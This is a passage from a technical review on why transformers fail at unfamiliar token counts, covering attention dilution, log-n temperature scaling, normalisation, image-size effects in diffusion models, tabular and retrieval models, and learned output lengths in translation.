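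Larger sets also make this task harder because the highest priorities are closer together, which the equal-competitor calculation leaves out. If priorities are drawn uniformly at random from their range, the top two are on average 1/17 of the range apart among 16 items and 1/4,097 apart among 4,096. The network could therefore fail because its weights are diluted or because its scores are too inexact to rank such close items.

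### Diluted weights or inexact scores?

One way to separate these causes is to read a trained network's scores at zero temperature, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate. If accuracy recovers, the ranking was right and dilution alone caused the errors. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, ran this test on several tasks and found both causes.

One task comes from the card game SET. Cards have several attributes, such as colour and shape, and three cards form a set if each attribute is the same on all three or different on all three. The network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a given card, so its candidates are pairs of cards. Mohsenvand first set the weights by hand to rule out training errors. A temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 cards failed on tables of 256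 or more. When the factor multiplying the scores grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the layer made no errors on tables of up to 364 cards.

The fixed temperatures worked for as long as they did because the tuning rule leaves a margin. Even if every pair were the nearest possible miss, their combined weight would be only half that of a set. Most pairs miss by more, so their actual combined weight is lower and the table can grow.

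Trained layers showed the same fault. Six layers trained on 8-card tables averaged 72.0% accuracy on tables of 364 cards. Multiplying their attention scores by 8 raised this to 99.7%, and setting the attention temperature to zero gave 99.8%, so dilution had caused nearly all the errors.

In maximum retrieval, zero temperature helped much less. Mohsenvand trained softmax networks on sets of up to 16 items, and even at zero temperature they were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their scores rose with priority, as they should, but each item's score also included a small offset that depended on its class. Across 20 networks, the offsets ranged from 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. The top two items in a set of 16 are rarely that close, so training had not penalised the error. Among 4,096 evenly spread items, roughly 8 to 25 lie within that distance of the top, and the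 network ranks them partly by class. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at that size to within 0.5 percentage points.

Another of Mohsenvand's networks compared priorities directly inside the layer. When trained with soft weights, it too fell to 42% on 4,096 items, but the same trained network was right on at least 99.96% of sets at zero temperature. Two networks can therefore lose similar accuracy on the same task for different reasons.

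Mohsenvand's softmax networks scored up to 18.5 percentage points below the published results, so the original networks may have had smaller offsets. But the original networks' scores may also have been inexact. In the original study, Veličković and colleagues used an adaptive temperature to sharpen spread-out attention without retraining the network, and accuracy on 4,096 items rose only from 22.6% to 24.9%. They avoided zero temperature because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

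### Averages over more tokens vary less

A head that averages over many tokens instead of attending to one also behaves differently at a new length. Suppose it weights $n$ tokens equally, and one entry of their value vectors has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently for each token. The average of that entry then has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the model was trained on 16 tokens and is run on 4,096, the standard deviation of the average falls by a factor of 16, so the next layer receives much smaller variations than it did in training.

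Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, prove that this variance also goes to zero for softmax attention with unequal scores. The proof assumes a fixed query, independent tokens from a finite vocabulary and value vectors that average zero. They also measured the effect in the first attention layer of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. With random tokens and no positional encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the simple calculation. It also fell clearly with ordinary sentences, whose tokens are not independent. Those sentences were within the model's training distribution, so the measurement shows that the statistics change but not that the change does harm.

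Li and colleagues looked for evidence of harm by training networks with one layer and one attention head on inputs of up to 16 tokens. Some applied layer normalisation directly after attention. This operation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The results below are averages over 100 training runs.

| Accuracy | 16 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
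|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum retrieval, standard | 99.6% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Maximum retrieval, normalised | 99.6% | 49.2% | 22.6% |
| Dictionary lookup, standard | 99.3% | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Dictionary lookup, normalised | 99.4% | 44.1% | 22.4% |

The gains are consistent but small compared with the losses. They are also much smaller than the difference between studies, since the standard network scored 44.2% on 4,096 items here and 22.6% in Veličković and colleagues' experiment. Normalisation and adaptive temperature together reached 58.9% on maximum retrieval with 4,096 items.

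Normalisation is only a partial remedy because it restores the size of the whole vector, not the part that depends on the input. If the value vectors do not average exactly zero, the attention output has a constant part and a part that varies with the input. As the input gets longer, the varying part shrinks while the constant part stays the same. Rescaling enlarges both, so it does not restore the balance between them. Li and colleagues found that with normalisation the overall spread of a vector's entries became more stable, but each single entry still varied less from input to input on longer sequences.

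Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, study a task in which every input token matters equally. The network must give equal probability to every vocabulary item that is missing from the input. They consider a one-layer model with uniform attention that scores missing items more than $C$ above present ones on inputs of one and two tokens. Under a further condition on how large the differences are, they prove that the model still ranks the items correctly at length $s$, but the guaranteed gap falls to $2C/s$. With $C=10$, the gap is 10 at length 2 and only 1 at length 20. A gap of 10 makes a missing item about 22,000 times as probable as a present one, while a gap of 1 makes it only about 2.7 times as probable.

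The loss comes from the factor $1/s$ in the average, and Zsámboki and colleagues propose normalising the attention output to counter it. If the value vectors are at right angles and equally long, their average has a length proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. Normalisation removes that factor, so the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$ instead of $1/s$. From length 2 to length 200, it would shrink tenfold instead of a hundredfold. They report that the method improved length generalisation on this task, on maximum retrieval and on several artificial languages.

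Chiang and Cholak prove that exact layer normalisation lets a network stay as confident as desired at any length. But in practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance before dividing, to avoid numerical problems. Once the signal's variance is well below that constant, normalisation can no longer bring the signal back to full size.

### Sharpening attention with length

The dilution formula suggests multiplying the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can see. Chiang and Cholak proposed this change. With a learned factor $s$ as well, the target's weight becomes

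$$a=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sD}}$$

If $sD=1$, the weight is just over one half at every length. As the input grows, the weight rises towards 1 if $sD$ is above 1 and falls towards 0 if it is below 1. Choosing $sD$ to give a weight of 0.75 at 1,000 tokens gives 0.68 at 100 tokens and 0.81 at 10,000. Without scaling, a weight of 0.75 at 1,000 tokens becomes 0.97 at 100 and 0.23 at 10,000.

With this change, Chiang and Cholak's networks learned the first-symbol task at all four training lengths and were perfect on strings of 1,000 symbols. The researchers also tested scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation, using BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. After training on sentences of at most 20 tokens, scaling raised BLEU on longer sentences modestly, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6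 without it, 32.5 with it).

Before choosing a scaling formula in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a 162-million-parameter language model with a separate learned multiplier for each number of visible tokens. The multipliers closely followed a straight line in $\log n$. He then gave each head its own learned $s$ and trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The scaled model could retrieve a seven-digit number from texts about ten times as long, while the standard model failed beyond short texts.

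Sharper attention may not explain the whole difference. Before these tests, Nakanishi increased the base of the rotary encoding fiftyfold in every model, which slows the rotations, and did not train the models further. The standard model got worse even on short texts, so part of the scaled model's advantage could be that this change harmed it less.

Switching a trained model to scaled attention helped much less than training with it from the start. Nakanishi chose the initial $s$ so that the multiplier averaged 1 over the training lengths, but the multiplier is only 0.39 when 10 tokens are visible. This makes attention less sharp than it was in training, which may explain why the switched model did worse on short texts.

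Another version multiplied the scores by $s\log n+b$, with a learned constant $b$. It reached the lowest training loss but did less well on long texts. This may be because $b$ sharpens attention equally at every length, so it can provide some of the sharpness needed in training while $s$ stays too small for longer inputs.

Dilution matters outside language too, and *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, also reviews temperature scaling as a remedy.

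### Why do the proposed scaling laws disagree?

Different studies have proposed multipliers that grow as $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ and $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that each can be right for a different arrangement of scores. They count the tokens whose scores lie within a distance $t$ of the highest score, including the highest itself, and call this number $N(t)$. The critical multiplier is

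$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

If the actual multiplier grows more slowly than $\Lambda$, the difference between the two largest attention weights goes to zero. If it grows faster, a single token takes all the attention. Some simple arrangements show how the laws arise:

- If every competitor is a fixed distance $D$ below the top, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t=D$, so $\Lambda=\log n/D$. This is the case behind the dilution formula.
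- If that distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$, $\Lambda$ grows as $(\log n)^2$.
- If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Most competitors fall further behind as $n$ grows, and $\Lambda$ grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.
- If the scores are evenly spaced over a fixed range $R$, the nearest competitor is about $R/n$ below the top, and $\Lambda$ is about $0.7n/R$.

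The last arrangement resembles maximum retrieval when scores rise in proportion to priority. To keep the top item separate, the multiplier would have to grow in proportion to $n$, so no power of $\log n$ is enough.

Hayase and Karakida also looked for the best power of $\log n$ in two models. For Qwen-7B-Chat, trained at a length of 8,192 tokens, the best exponent was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. For a 124-million-parameter GPT with a learned multiplier at each position, the best exponents were between about 0.35 and 0.5. Estimates from the attention scores alone were also above 1 for Qwen (1.74 to 2.33) and below 1 for the small model (0.52 to 0.69) in all eight comparisons.

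The agreement is rough for the small model, where one setting gave 0.42 by one method and 0.69 by the other. Different exponents also change the scores less than one might expect. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 multiplies Qwen's scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33. The theory's main limitation, which Hayase and Karakida acknowledge, is that it takes the scores as given. It does not yet derive their arrangement from the architecture or the training data, so one has to run a trained model to find its exponent.

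One exponent may not suit a whole model either. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) learned a separate multiplier curve for each head of a 120-million-parameter language model. The curves differed considerably between heads, and a straight line in $\log n$ fitted many of them poorly.

### What scaling cannot repair

Multiplying all of a head's scores by the same positive number does not change their order. If the wrong token has the highest score, as in Mohsenvand's maximum-retrieval networks, sharper attention gives it even more weight. Scaling also does not change the positional encoding. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) finds that Scalable-Softmax improves retrieval from long texts with almost all the encodings tested, but that a good encoding is still necessary.

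In networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, errors can also build up from one pass to the next. Mohsenvand found this in a network trained to search graphs depth-first. At the search depths seen in training, the correct answer scored about 15 units higher than the next-best answer. At greater depths, this margin fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, where a negative margin means a wrong answer. Rebuilding the network's state on every pass from yes-or-no comparisons, instead of carrying real numbers forward, prevented this loss.

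Another way to limit dilution is to let attention weights be exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with α-entmax, which gives zero weight to every token whose score is below a threshold. Adding a token below the threshold therefore leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas under softmax it always reduces them. They also added a learned scaling, because a fixed threshold can discard too much when many tokens are relevant. With this scaling, their model reached 95.3% on an associative recall task with about 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64 tokens.

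Scaling can even introduce an error into a head that counts tokens by comparing them with a BoS token. Such a head relies on a fixed ratio between the weight of one counted token and that of the BoS token. If their scores differ by $g$, multiplying the scores by $\log n$ makes this ratio $n^{g}$, which changes with length. With $g=0.1$, cutting the input from 512 to 300 tokens lowers the ratio, and with it the count, by about 5%. The count stays correct only if the two scores are equal or a later layer corrects for the length.

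## Where does a changed token count harm models in use?

Users of some models routinely change the token count when they ask an image generator for a larger picture, give a tabular model a longer table, or search a bigger collection of documents. The model may then receive ten or more times as many tokens as in training. Other things often change at the same time, so attention does not always cause the damage.

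### Picture size is a token count

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it over many steps. Its attention layers process the picture as a grid of patches, with one token per patch, so doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. FLUX.1, an open model, processes 4,096 image tokens at its default size of 1024×1024 pixels and 65,536 at 4096×4096.

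Jin, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Diffusion Model Adaptation for Variable-Sized Text-to-Image Synthesis*, noticed that pictures smaller than the training size tend to show incomplete objects, while larger ones repeat objects in a jumble. They traced both faults to attention entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, which measures how widely token $i$ spreads its attention. It is zero when one token gets all the weight and $\log N$ when all $N$ tokens get the same weight. If a token's attention scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, then for large $N$

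$$\text{entropy}\approx\log N-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The attention entropy equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the attention-weighted average score. For $N$ tokens whose scores are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the denominator is about $N e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$ and the weighted average is about $\mu+\sigma^2$, so the entropy is about $\log N - \sigma^2/2$. Since the variance does not depend on $N$, using four times as many tokens for an image raises the entropy by $\log 4\approx1.39$.

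The formula implies that each token spreads its attention over about $Ne^{-\sigma^2/2}$ tokens, which is the same fraction of the picture at every size. That might be exactly right for a larger version of the same scene, so the formula alone does not show harm. The evidence for harm comes from what happens when the attention is corrected.

Jin and colleagues multiply the scores by $\sqrt{\log N/\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in training. This makes $\sigma^2$ grow in proportion to $\log N$. The entropy still rises with picture size but stays at a fixed fraction of its maximum. The correction is small. In a layer with 4,096 tokens at a training size of 512×512, it multiplies the scores by 0.90 for a 224×224 picture and by 1.05 for a 768×768 one.

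They applied it to two models without retraining and measured FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Stable Diffusion scored 19.8 and Latent Diffusion 20.4 at their training sizes.

| Model and training size | Picture size | FID, original | FID, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 512×512 | 224×224 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, 512×512 | 768×768 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
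| Latent Diffusion, 256×256 | 128×128 | 65.3 | 57.6 |
| Latent Diffusion, 256×256 | 384×384 | 20.5 | 20.4 |

The correction improved FID at all ten sizes tested and raised human ratings of Stable Diffusion's pictures at all five of its sizes. But it removed about 60% of the excess FID at 224×224 and only 15% at 768×768. Either the correction is too weak for larger pictures, or most of the damage there has another source. That source may be Stable Diffusion's convolutions, each of which covers a smaller share of a larger picture.

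### A fixed prompt among more image tokens

In FLUX and many other recent generators, the words of the prompt and the patches of the picture share one softmax. The number of text tokens stays the same while that of image tokens grows with the area. If the text receives 30% of an image token's attention at the training size, its share drops to 2.6% with 16 times as many image tokens and unchanged scores.

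*TIDE* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restores the ratio by adding $\ln\lambda$ to the score of every text token, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which the number of pixels grew. For $\lambda=16$, this adds 2.77 to each score and so multiplies the text's part of the denominator by 16. The text's share returns to 30% in this example, and the relative weights of the words stay the same. Sharpening all attention equally cannot do this, because it shifts weight towards the few tokens that already had high scores. In the paper's examples, sharpening recovered the main subject of a picture but lost the background and style described in the prompt.

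The method also sharpens attention strongly at the start of denoising and reduces the sharpening towards the end. Diffusion models determine the overall layout in the early steps and the fine detail in the late ones, and constant sharpening left speckles and irregular grids in the detail.

An ablation with 50 prompts at 4096×4096 separates the effects of the two parts. The baseline already rescaled the positions and sharpened the attention. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

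| FLUX at 4096×4096 | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.60 | −0.44 |
| Text correction only | 26.60 | 0.66 |
| Step-dependent temperature only | 23.28 | −0.30 |
| Both | 26.76 | 0.86 |

The text correction thus accounts for nearly all of the measured gain. Tests of other values only loosely support its predicted size. At 4096×4096, adding 3.0 gave a higher CLIP score than the predicted 2.77 (27.25 against 26.76) but a lower ImageReward (0.71 against 0.86). At 2048×2048, with four times as many image tokens as in training, the correction barely changed the CLIP score, from 29.10 to 29.12. A fourfold change in the ratio evidently harms the model's output much less than a sixteenfold one.

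### Position codes and the noise schedule change too

A larger picture also contains positions that never occurred in training. It needs a different noise schedule (how much noise remains at each step) because the same amount of noise hides less of a larger picture.

FLUX adjusts its noise schedule with a parameter that rises linearly with the number of image tokens, from 0.5 at 256 tokens to 1.15 at 4,096. *TIDE* notes in its appendix that extending this line to 65,536 tokens gives about 11.5. The picture then remains almost pure noise for 27 of the 28 steps, and the last step has to remove nearly all the noise. This length-shift failure comes from a formula outside the network. Making the parameter grow with the logarithm of the token count gives 1.8 instead. *TIDE* used the logarithmic version for every method it compared, so its ablation does not mix the effect of the schedule with that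 of attention.

In *Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) separate all three causes, though only by adding one fix after another. They trained a generator on 256×256 pictures and gave the rows and columns random, increasing position numbers from a range large enough for bigger pictures, so the model saw every position code in training. At 512×512, plain extrapolation of rotary positions gave an FID of 28.35, and random positions lowered it to 20.78. Training on crops, with the crop's coordinates as an extra input, lowered it to 19.12. Scaling attention by the ratio of the logarithms of the token counts then lowered it to 18.33, and shifting the noise schedule lowered it to 17.95.

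Positions account for most of this improvement. The attention step's gain of 0.79 FID at 512×512 is small but probably real. The formulas for the last two repairs change nothing at the training size of 256×256, yet FID still moved by 0.07 and 0.10 there. Those shifts give a rough idea of the measurement noise, and the 0.79 gain is well above it.

Attention matters more in larger models and at larger image sizes. *SEGA* (Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) reports results for FLUX at 4096×4096 that separate the effect of positions from that of attention. All rows below except the first use the same method, NTK, to stretch the rotary positions.

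| FLUX at 4096×4096 | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.34 | −0.72 | 183.3 |
| Stretched positions | 25.52 | −0.29 | 182.3 |
| Stretched positions, fixed attention scaling | 28.38 | 0.66 | 162.9 |
| Stretched positions, SEGA | 29.22 | 1.26 | 150.1 |

SEGA scales each pair of entries in the rotary encoding separately. Fast-rotating pairs distinguish neighbouring patches and so affect fine texture, while slow ones affect the layout. At each denoising step, SEGA measures how much of the unfinished picture's variation is coarse and how much is fine. It then scales up the pairs that correspond to weak frequencies more than the others, but treats all pairs nearly alike while the picture is still mostly noise.

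One reason attention matters more here could be that going from 1024×1024 to 4096×4096 multiplies the number of tokens by 16 but the range of positions along each side by only 4. Effect sizes are hard to compare between papers, though. Unmodified FLUX has a CLIP score of 25.34 in this table and 13.46 in *TIDE*'s main comparison, although both used prompts from the same collection. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from *TIDE*'s method.

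Some image generators have no noise schedule at all. Infinity, the model studied by Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtraVAR*, builds a picture in 13 passes from coarse to fine. The researchers adapted it from 1024×1024 to 2560×2560 pixels by changing its positions pass by pass and calibrating the attention of each head. For the calibration, they record a head's entropy divided by $\log N$ at the training size. At the new size, they compute a multiplier that brings it back to roughly that value:

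$$\alpha=1+\frac{(H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{train}})\log N}{V}$$

Here $H$ is the normalised entropy and $V$ is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. A head whose attention has not spread out keeps a multiplier of 1. The calibration applies only in the last passes and only to heads with focused attention, defined as a normalised entropy below 0.3 in training.

The baseline scored 0.40 on a test of whether objects have the colours the prompt assigns them. Calibrating attention alone raised the score to 0.42, the new positions alone raised it to 0.53, and both together raised it to 0.59. Calibration therefore added 0.02 while the positions were still wrong and 0.06 once they were corrected, so an ablation that tests calibration only on its own can underestimate its benefit.

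### Tables with more rows

*TabICLv2* predicts a column of a table, such as whether a customer will repay a loan, without training on that table. It takes the labelled rows as in-context examples, and each unlabelled row attends to them. The softmax therefore runs over $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of labelled rows.

Training on long tables is expensive, so most of the pretraining used short ones:

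| Stage | Steps | Rows per synthetic table | Share of rows with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,024 | 30–90% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 400 to 10,240 | 80% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 400 to 60,000 | 80% |

About 91% of the steps thus had between roughly 300 and 920 labelled rows. To help the model with longer tables, the designers made the attention scaling depend on $n$ and on the query. They multiply each entry of a query vector $q$ by

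$$f(\log n)\cdot\big(1+\tanh g(q)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small learned networks. The first factor generalises Scalable-Softmax's multiplier, $s\log n$. The second lies between 0 and 2, so a query that needs a sharp lookup can receive more scaling than one that needs a broad average.

An artificial test examined the effect of $n$ directly by giving the model one labelled example of one class, called the anchor, and a growing number of labelled examples of another class in four clusters. The model had to classify 20 points close to the anchor. The test compared three versions of the model, all trained only on first-stage tables, with different scaling. Without scaling, accuracy fell and attention spread out as examples were added, and the region assigned to the anchor's class had collapsed by 15,000 examples. The version with Scalable-Softmax also degraded, but later. The version with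 query-dependent scaling still classified every point correctly at 15,000 examples, about 16 times the largest number of labelled rows in its training.

The test's premise is debatable, since one example among 15,000 could also be a labelling error, and a cautious classifier might reasonably ignore it. But the test does show that the learned function $f$ kept working far outside its training range. $\log n$ was at most 6.8 in training and reached 9.6 in the test.

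Evidence from real tables is less direct. In the main ablation, which covered 60 datasets, the model with query-dependent scaling had a win rate of about 64% against the same model without it. But these tests used at most 2,048 labelled rows, little more than twice the first-stage maximum, so much of the gain may come from more flexible attention at familiar sizes rather than from better length generalization.

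The finished model also outperforms its closest rival, RealTabPFN-2.5, on tables with more than 20,000 rows, and it remains strong on two datasets with about 600,000. But it had also gone through the second and third stages, which improved results most on large datasets. The effect of the scaling therefore cannot be separated here from the effect of training on more varied lengths.

### Searching a million tokens

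Retrieval provides the cleanest example of a change in token count, because one study kept positions within their training range. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BlockSearch, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a whole collection of documents and answer a query with the four-digit code of the relevant one. Every training collection contained 256 documents, while test collections contained up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

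Each document attends only to itself, and its positions restart at zero. The query always starts at position 300 and attends to everything, so a larger collection adds tokens to the query's softmax without adding new positions. Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the documents random codes at each training step instead of numbering them in order. With ordered numbering, most of the codes in a large collection had never occurred in training. A model trained that way was close to 0% correct on 5,000 documents, whereas the same recipe with random codes reached 15.0% on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries.

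The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO queries for which the first answer was correct. The dense retriever is a conventional system built from the same language model. It turns each document into one vector and scores the document by comparing that vector with the query's, without a softmax across documents.

| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
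| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| BlockSearch, learned sink | 96.5 | 75.2 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| BlockSearch, $\log N$ scaling | 95.5 | 74.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| BlockSearch, 256 documents kept | 96.0 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |

The dense retriever also drops to about 20%, so much of the decline is unrelated to attention. Larger collections are harder to search because they contain more documents that nearly answer the query. The damage specific to BlockSearch is the gap between the first two rows, which opens only beyond 1,000 documents, about four times the number used in training.

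Gollapudi and colleagues examined layer 19 of 28, where the model settles on the first digit of the code. With 500 documents, the relevant document supplied 91% of the layer's attention output, measured by vector length. With 10,000 documents, it supplied 1%, although the total output vector was only 36% shorter. Later layers therefore receive a vector of fairly normal size that comes almost entirely from the wrong documents.

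They call this attention dilution, but the larger denominator directly explains only part of it, according to their own figures. In the six heads that retrieve documents, the relevant document's share of attention fell from 82% to 0.2%. Making the collection 20 times as large would by itself divide the document's odds by 20, leaving a share of about 19%, but the odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800. In natural logarithms, the collection's growth accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 units, and the rest comes from a fall in the relevant document's score relative to the others.

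The architecture suggests that the fall begins in the earlier layers, which all attend to the whole collection. A document attends only to itself, so its keys are almost the same in a large collection as in a small one. The query's vector must therefore have changed. Dilution in the earlier layers could have degraded it before layer 19, and competition from more similar documents would add to this. The study does not measure the two effects separately.

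### Why $\log N$ scaling beat the learned sink

The first repair multiplies the attention scores by $s\log N$, with a learned $s$ for each layer. It closed most of the gap to the dense retriever on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, it raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 56.8%, compared with 79.5% for the dense retriever. Every training collection had 256 documents, so $\log N$ hardly varied in training. The model therefore could not learn how sharpness should depend on $N$, and any increase in sharpness with $N$ came from the formula. At 10,000 documents, the relevant document still received only about 2% of the attention in the retrieving heads.

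The second repair adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts as an attention sink with a value of zero. Gollapudi and colleagues wanted this constant to respond to the size of the collection, so they raised it in training according to a size drawn at random between 128 and 5,000. But the collection always had 256 documents in training, so the drawn size was unrelated to the actual size. They also switched the sink off for the tests, and leaving it on raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

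The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sink could learn a useful length signal from collections that vary in size. A sink probably wouldn't help much anyway, because an extra term in the denominator reduces every document's weight by the same factor. Within a head, the relevant document's weight relative to the others stays the same.

The third repair ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and keeps only the 256 highest-scoring ones from layer 17 onwards. Every training collection also had 256 documents, so the later layers again process the number they were trained on. On HotpotQA, this reached 78.5% with 10,000 documents, just below the dense retriever.

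### Tuned to a count or reading it?

None of these studies shows a model using a fixed number of tokens to measure something else, as the bracket-counting networks did. The image generators and BlockSearch behave like models whose weights are tuned to the training token count. Their outputs get worse as the count changes, and adjusting the sharpness of attention or removing surplus tokens repairs part of the damage. *TabICLv2* uses a count, but its designers supply the true value of $n$, so the model need not infer it from something that happened to be constant.

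Text tokens in image generation most resemble the bias tokens of the counting networks, because their number stays fixed while the number of image tokens grows. But text tokens also carry the content of the prompt, and the observed damage is that pictures omit some of it. If a generator also inferred picture size from the ratio of text to image tokens, adding empty text tokens at a constant picture size should change the composition. The *TIDE* experiments change the weight of the text but not the number of text tokens, so they don't test this prediction.

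BlockSearch may similarly depend on a token count. Each document begins with its own BoS token, so every training input contained 256 of them, and their number grows with the collection. Six further heads in layer 19 act as attention sinks and give the relevant document a share of exactly $1/N$, from which a network could infer the size of the collection. Adding BoS tokens without documents would show whether any later layer depends on this signal.

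## Do models learn the length of their training sequences itself?

A model stops writing by producing an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which ends every training output. If all training outputs have between 11 and 15 tokens before it, the EOS token always falls between positions 12 and 16. The model can learn to stop when the task is done, but it can also learn that outputs never end outside this range, and the two rules never conflict during training.

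### Translations that keep to the training length

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) were the first to show clearly that transformers learn such a range. They trained a separate small transformer for each of six operations on strings of zeros and ones, using only training strings of 11 to 15 characters.

| Accuracy by input length | 0–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
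| Add a character at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first character | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a character at the start | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last character | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse | 0.0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The test strings of 11 to 15 characters were new to the networks, so the high scores on them do not come from memorised answers. The scores on short strings probably overstate how well the networks do. The short test set had 1,000 different strings, and only 511 strings of up to eight characters exist, so at least 489 were nine or ten characters long.

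A learned output length cannot explain all the results in the table. On short strings, accuracy was 52.5% when the task was to remove the first character and 0.1% when it was to remove the last, although both tasks produce outputs of equal length. Removing the last character may be harder because the network has to stop copying one step before the input ends.

Variš and Bojar then tested English-to-Czech translation. They grouped sentence pairs by the number of tokens in the Czech sentence, in steps of ten, and trained one model per group. On each group of test sentences, the two best models were the one trained on that length and one trained on all the data. Models trained on longer sentences wrote longer translations. When the correct translation had at most ten tokens, the model trained on 71 to 80 tokens wrote one about ten times as long. A model that kept to its training length would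 produce roughly this ratio, since 75 tokens is ten times 7.5.

The models reached these lengths by leaving out content or repeating it. Given a sentence about a company that closed its headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago, the model trained on up to ten tokens left out the place and the date. The model trained on 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence twice.

The groups ranged from 30.9 million sentence pairs down to 0.4 million, so some of the models may have been weak. But Variš and Bojar also trained models on groups sorted by English length. When they sent each test sentence to the model for its length, these models together scored 18.9 BLEU, compared with 19.1 for a single model trained on everything, so the specialised models translated adequately at their own lengths.

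In another experiment, Variš and Bojar tested whether models need long sentences in training or only long sequences. They joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on examples made from two or three sentences did about as well as a model trained on real sentences of that length, so long sequences were enough for them even though no single sentence was long. A model trained on examples made from six very short sentences did worse on test sentences of more than 40 tokens, possibly because it had never seen a grammatical link that spanned more than ten tokens.

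These models store the range of familiar lengths in their weights, as the linear regression layer does with the number of examples. No token acts as a reference whose number could change. Their outputs should stay near the training length whatever the input, whereas those of the bracket-counting networks should be wrong by a constant ratio.

### Unable to continue, or only stopping early?

An output that is too short counts as wrong even if every token in it is right. A network that fails on longer strings might therefore be unable to perform the task on them, or it might be able to but stop too soon. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, designed a test to distinguish these two failures. They trained networks with one layer and one attention head to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, or to reverse the string. In the main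 experiments, the training strings had 31 to 40 letters.

In a second version of each task, one c followed the answer, and d's then filled the sequence to a total of 70 tokens. The c now marked the end of the answer, and the EOS token always came after token 70. If the EOS token alone caused the early stopping, this padding should have prevented it.

In both versions and for all three functions, the error rate climbed quickly towards 100% once inputs exceeded the training length. When copying or swapping, the networks usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped or, in the padded version, switched to padding. They had evidently learned how long an answer lasts, regardless of which token ends it. Unfamiliar output positions probably did not cause the failure in the padded version, because training covered all 70 positions.

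On shorter inputs, however, networks trained only to copy or only to swap made almost no errors and ended their answers at positions where no training answer had ended. The copying result is better than the 62.6% in the earlier study, perhaps because Zavoral and colleagues trained for 400 passes over the data instead of 100. Reversal failed on shorter inputs too. To write the first letter of a reversed string, a network has to find the last letter of the input, whose position depends on the input's length.

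The padding also brought two learned lengths into conflict. In training, the whole output always had 70 tokens, and the padding had 30 to 39. A ten-letter answer needs 60 padding tokens to reach 70, but the familiar amount of padding would end the output at 40 to 49 tokens. Early in training, the copying and swapping networks ended the padding too soon only for very short inputs. Later they did so for more and more input lengths, and the amount of padding stayed close to the training range, so the fixed total had less influence than the padding range. Some outputs, however, ended after only 5 to 15 padding tokens, which fits neither length.

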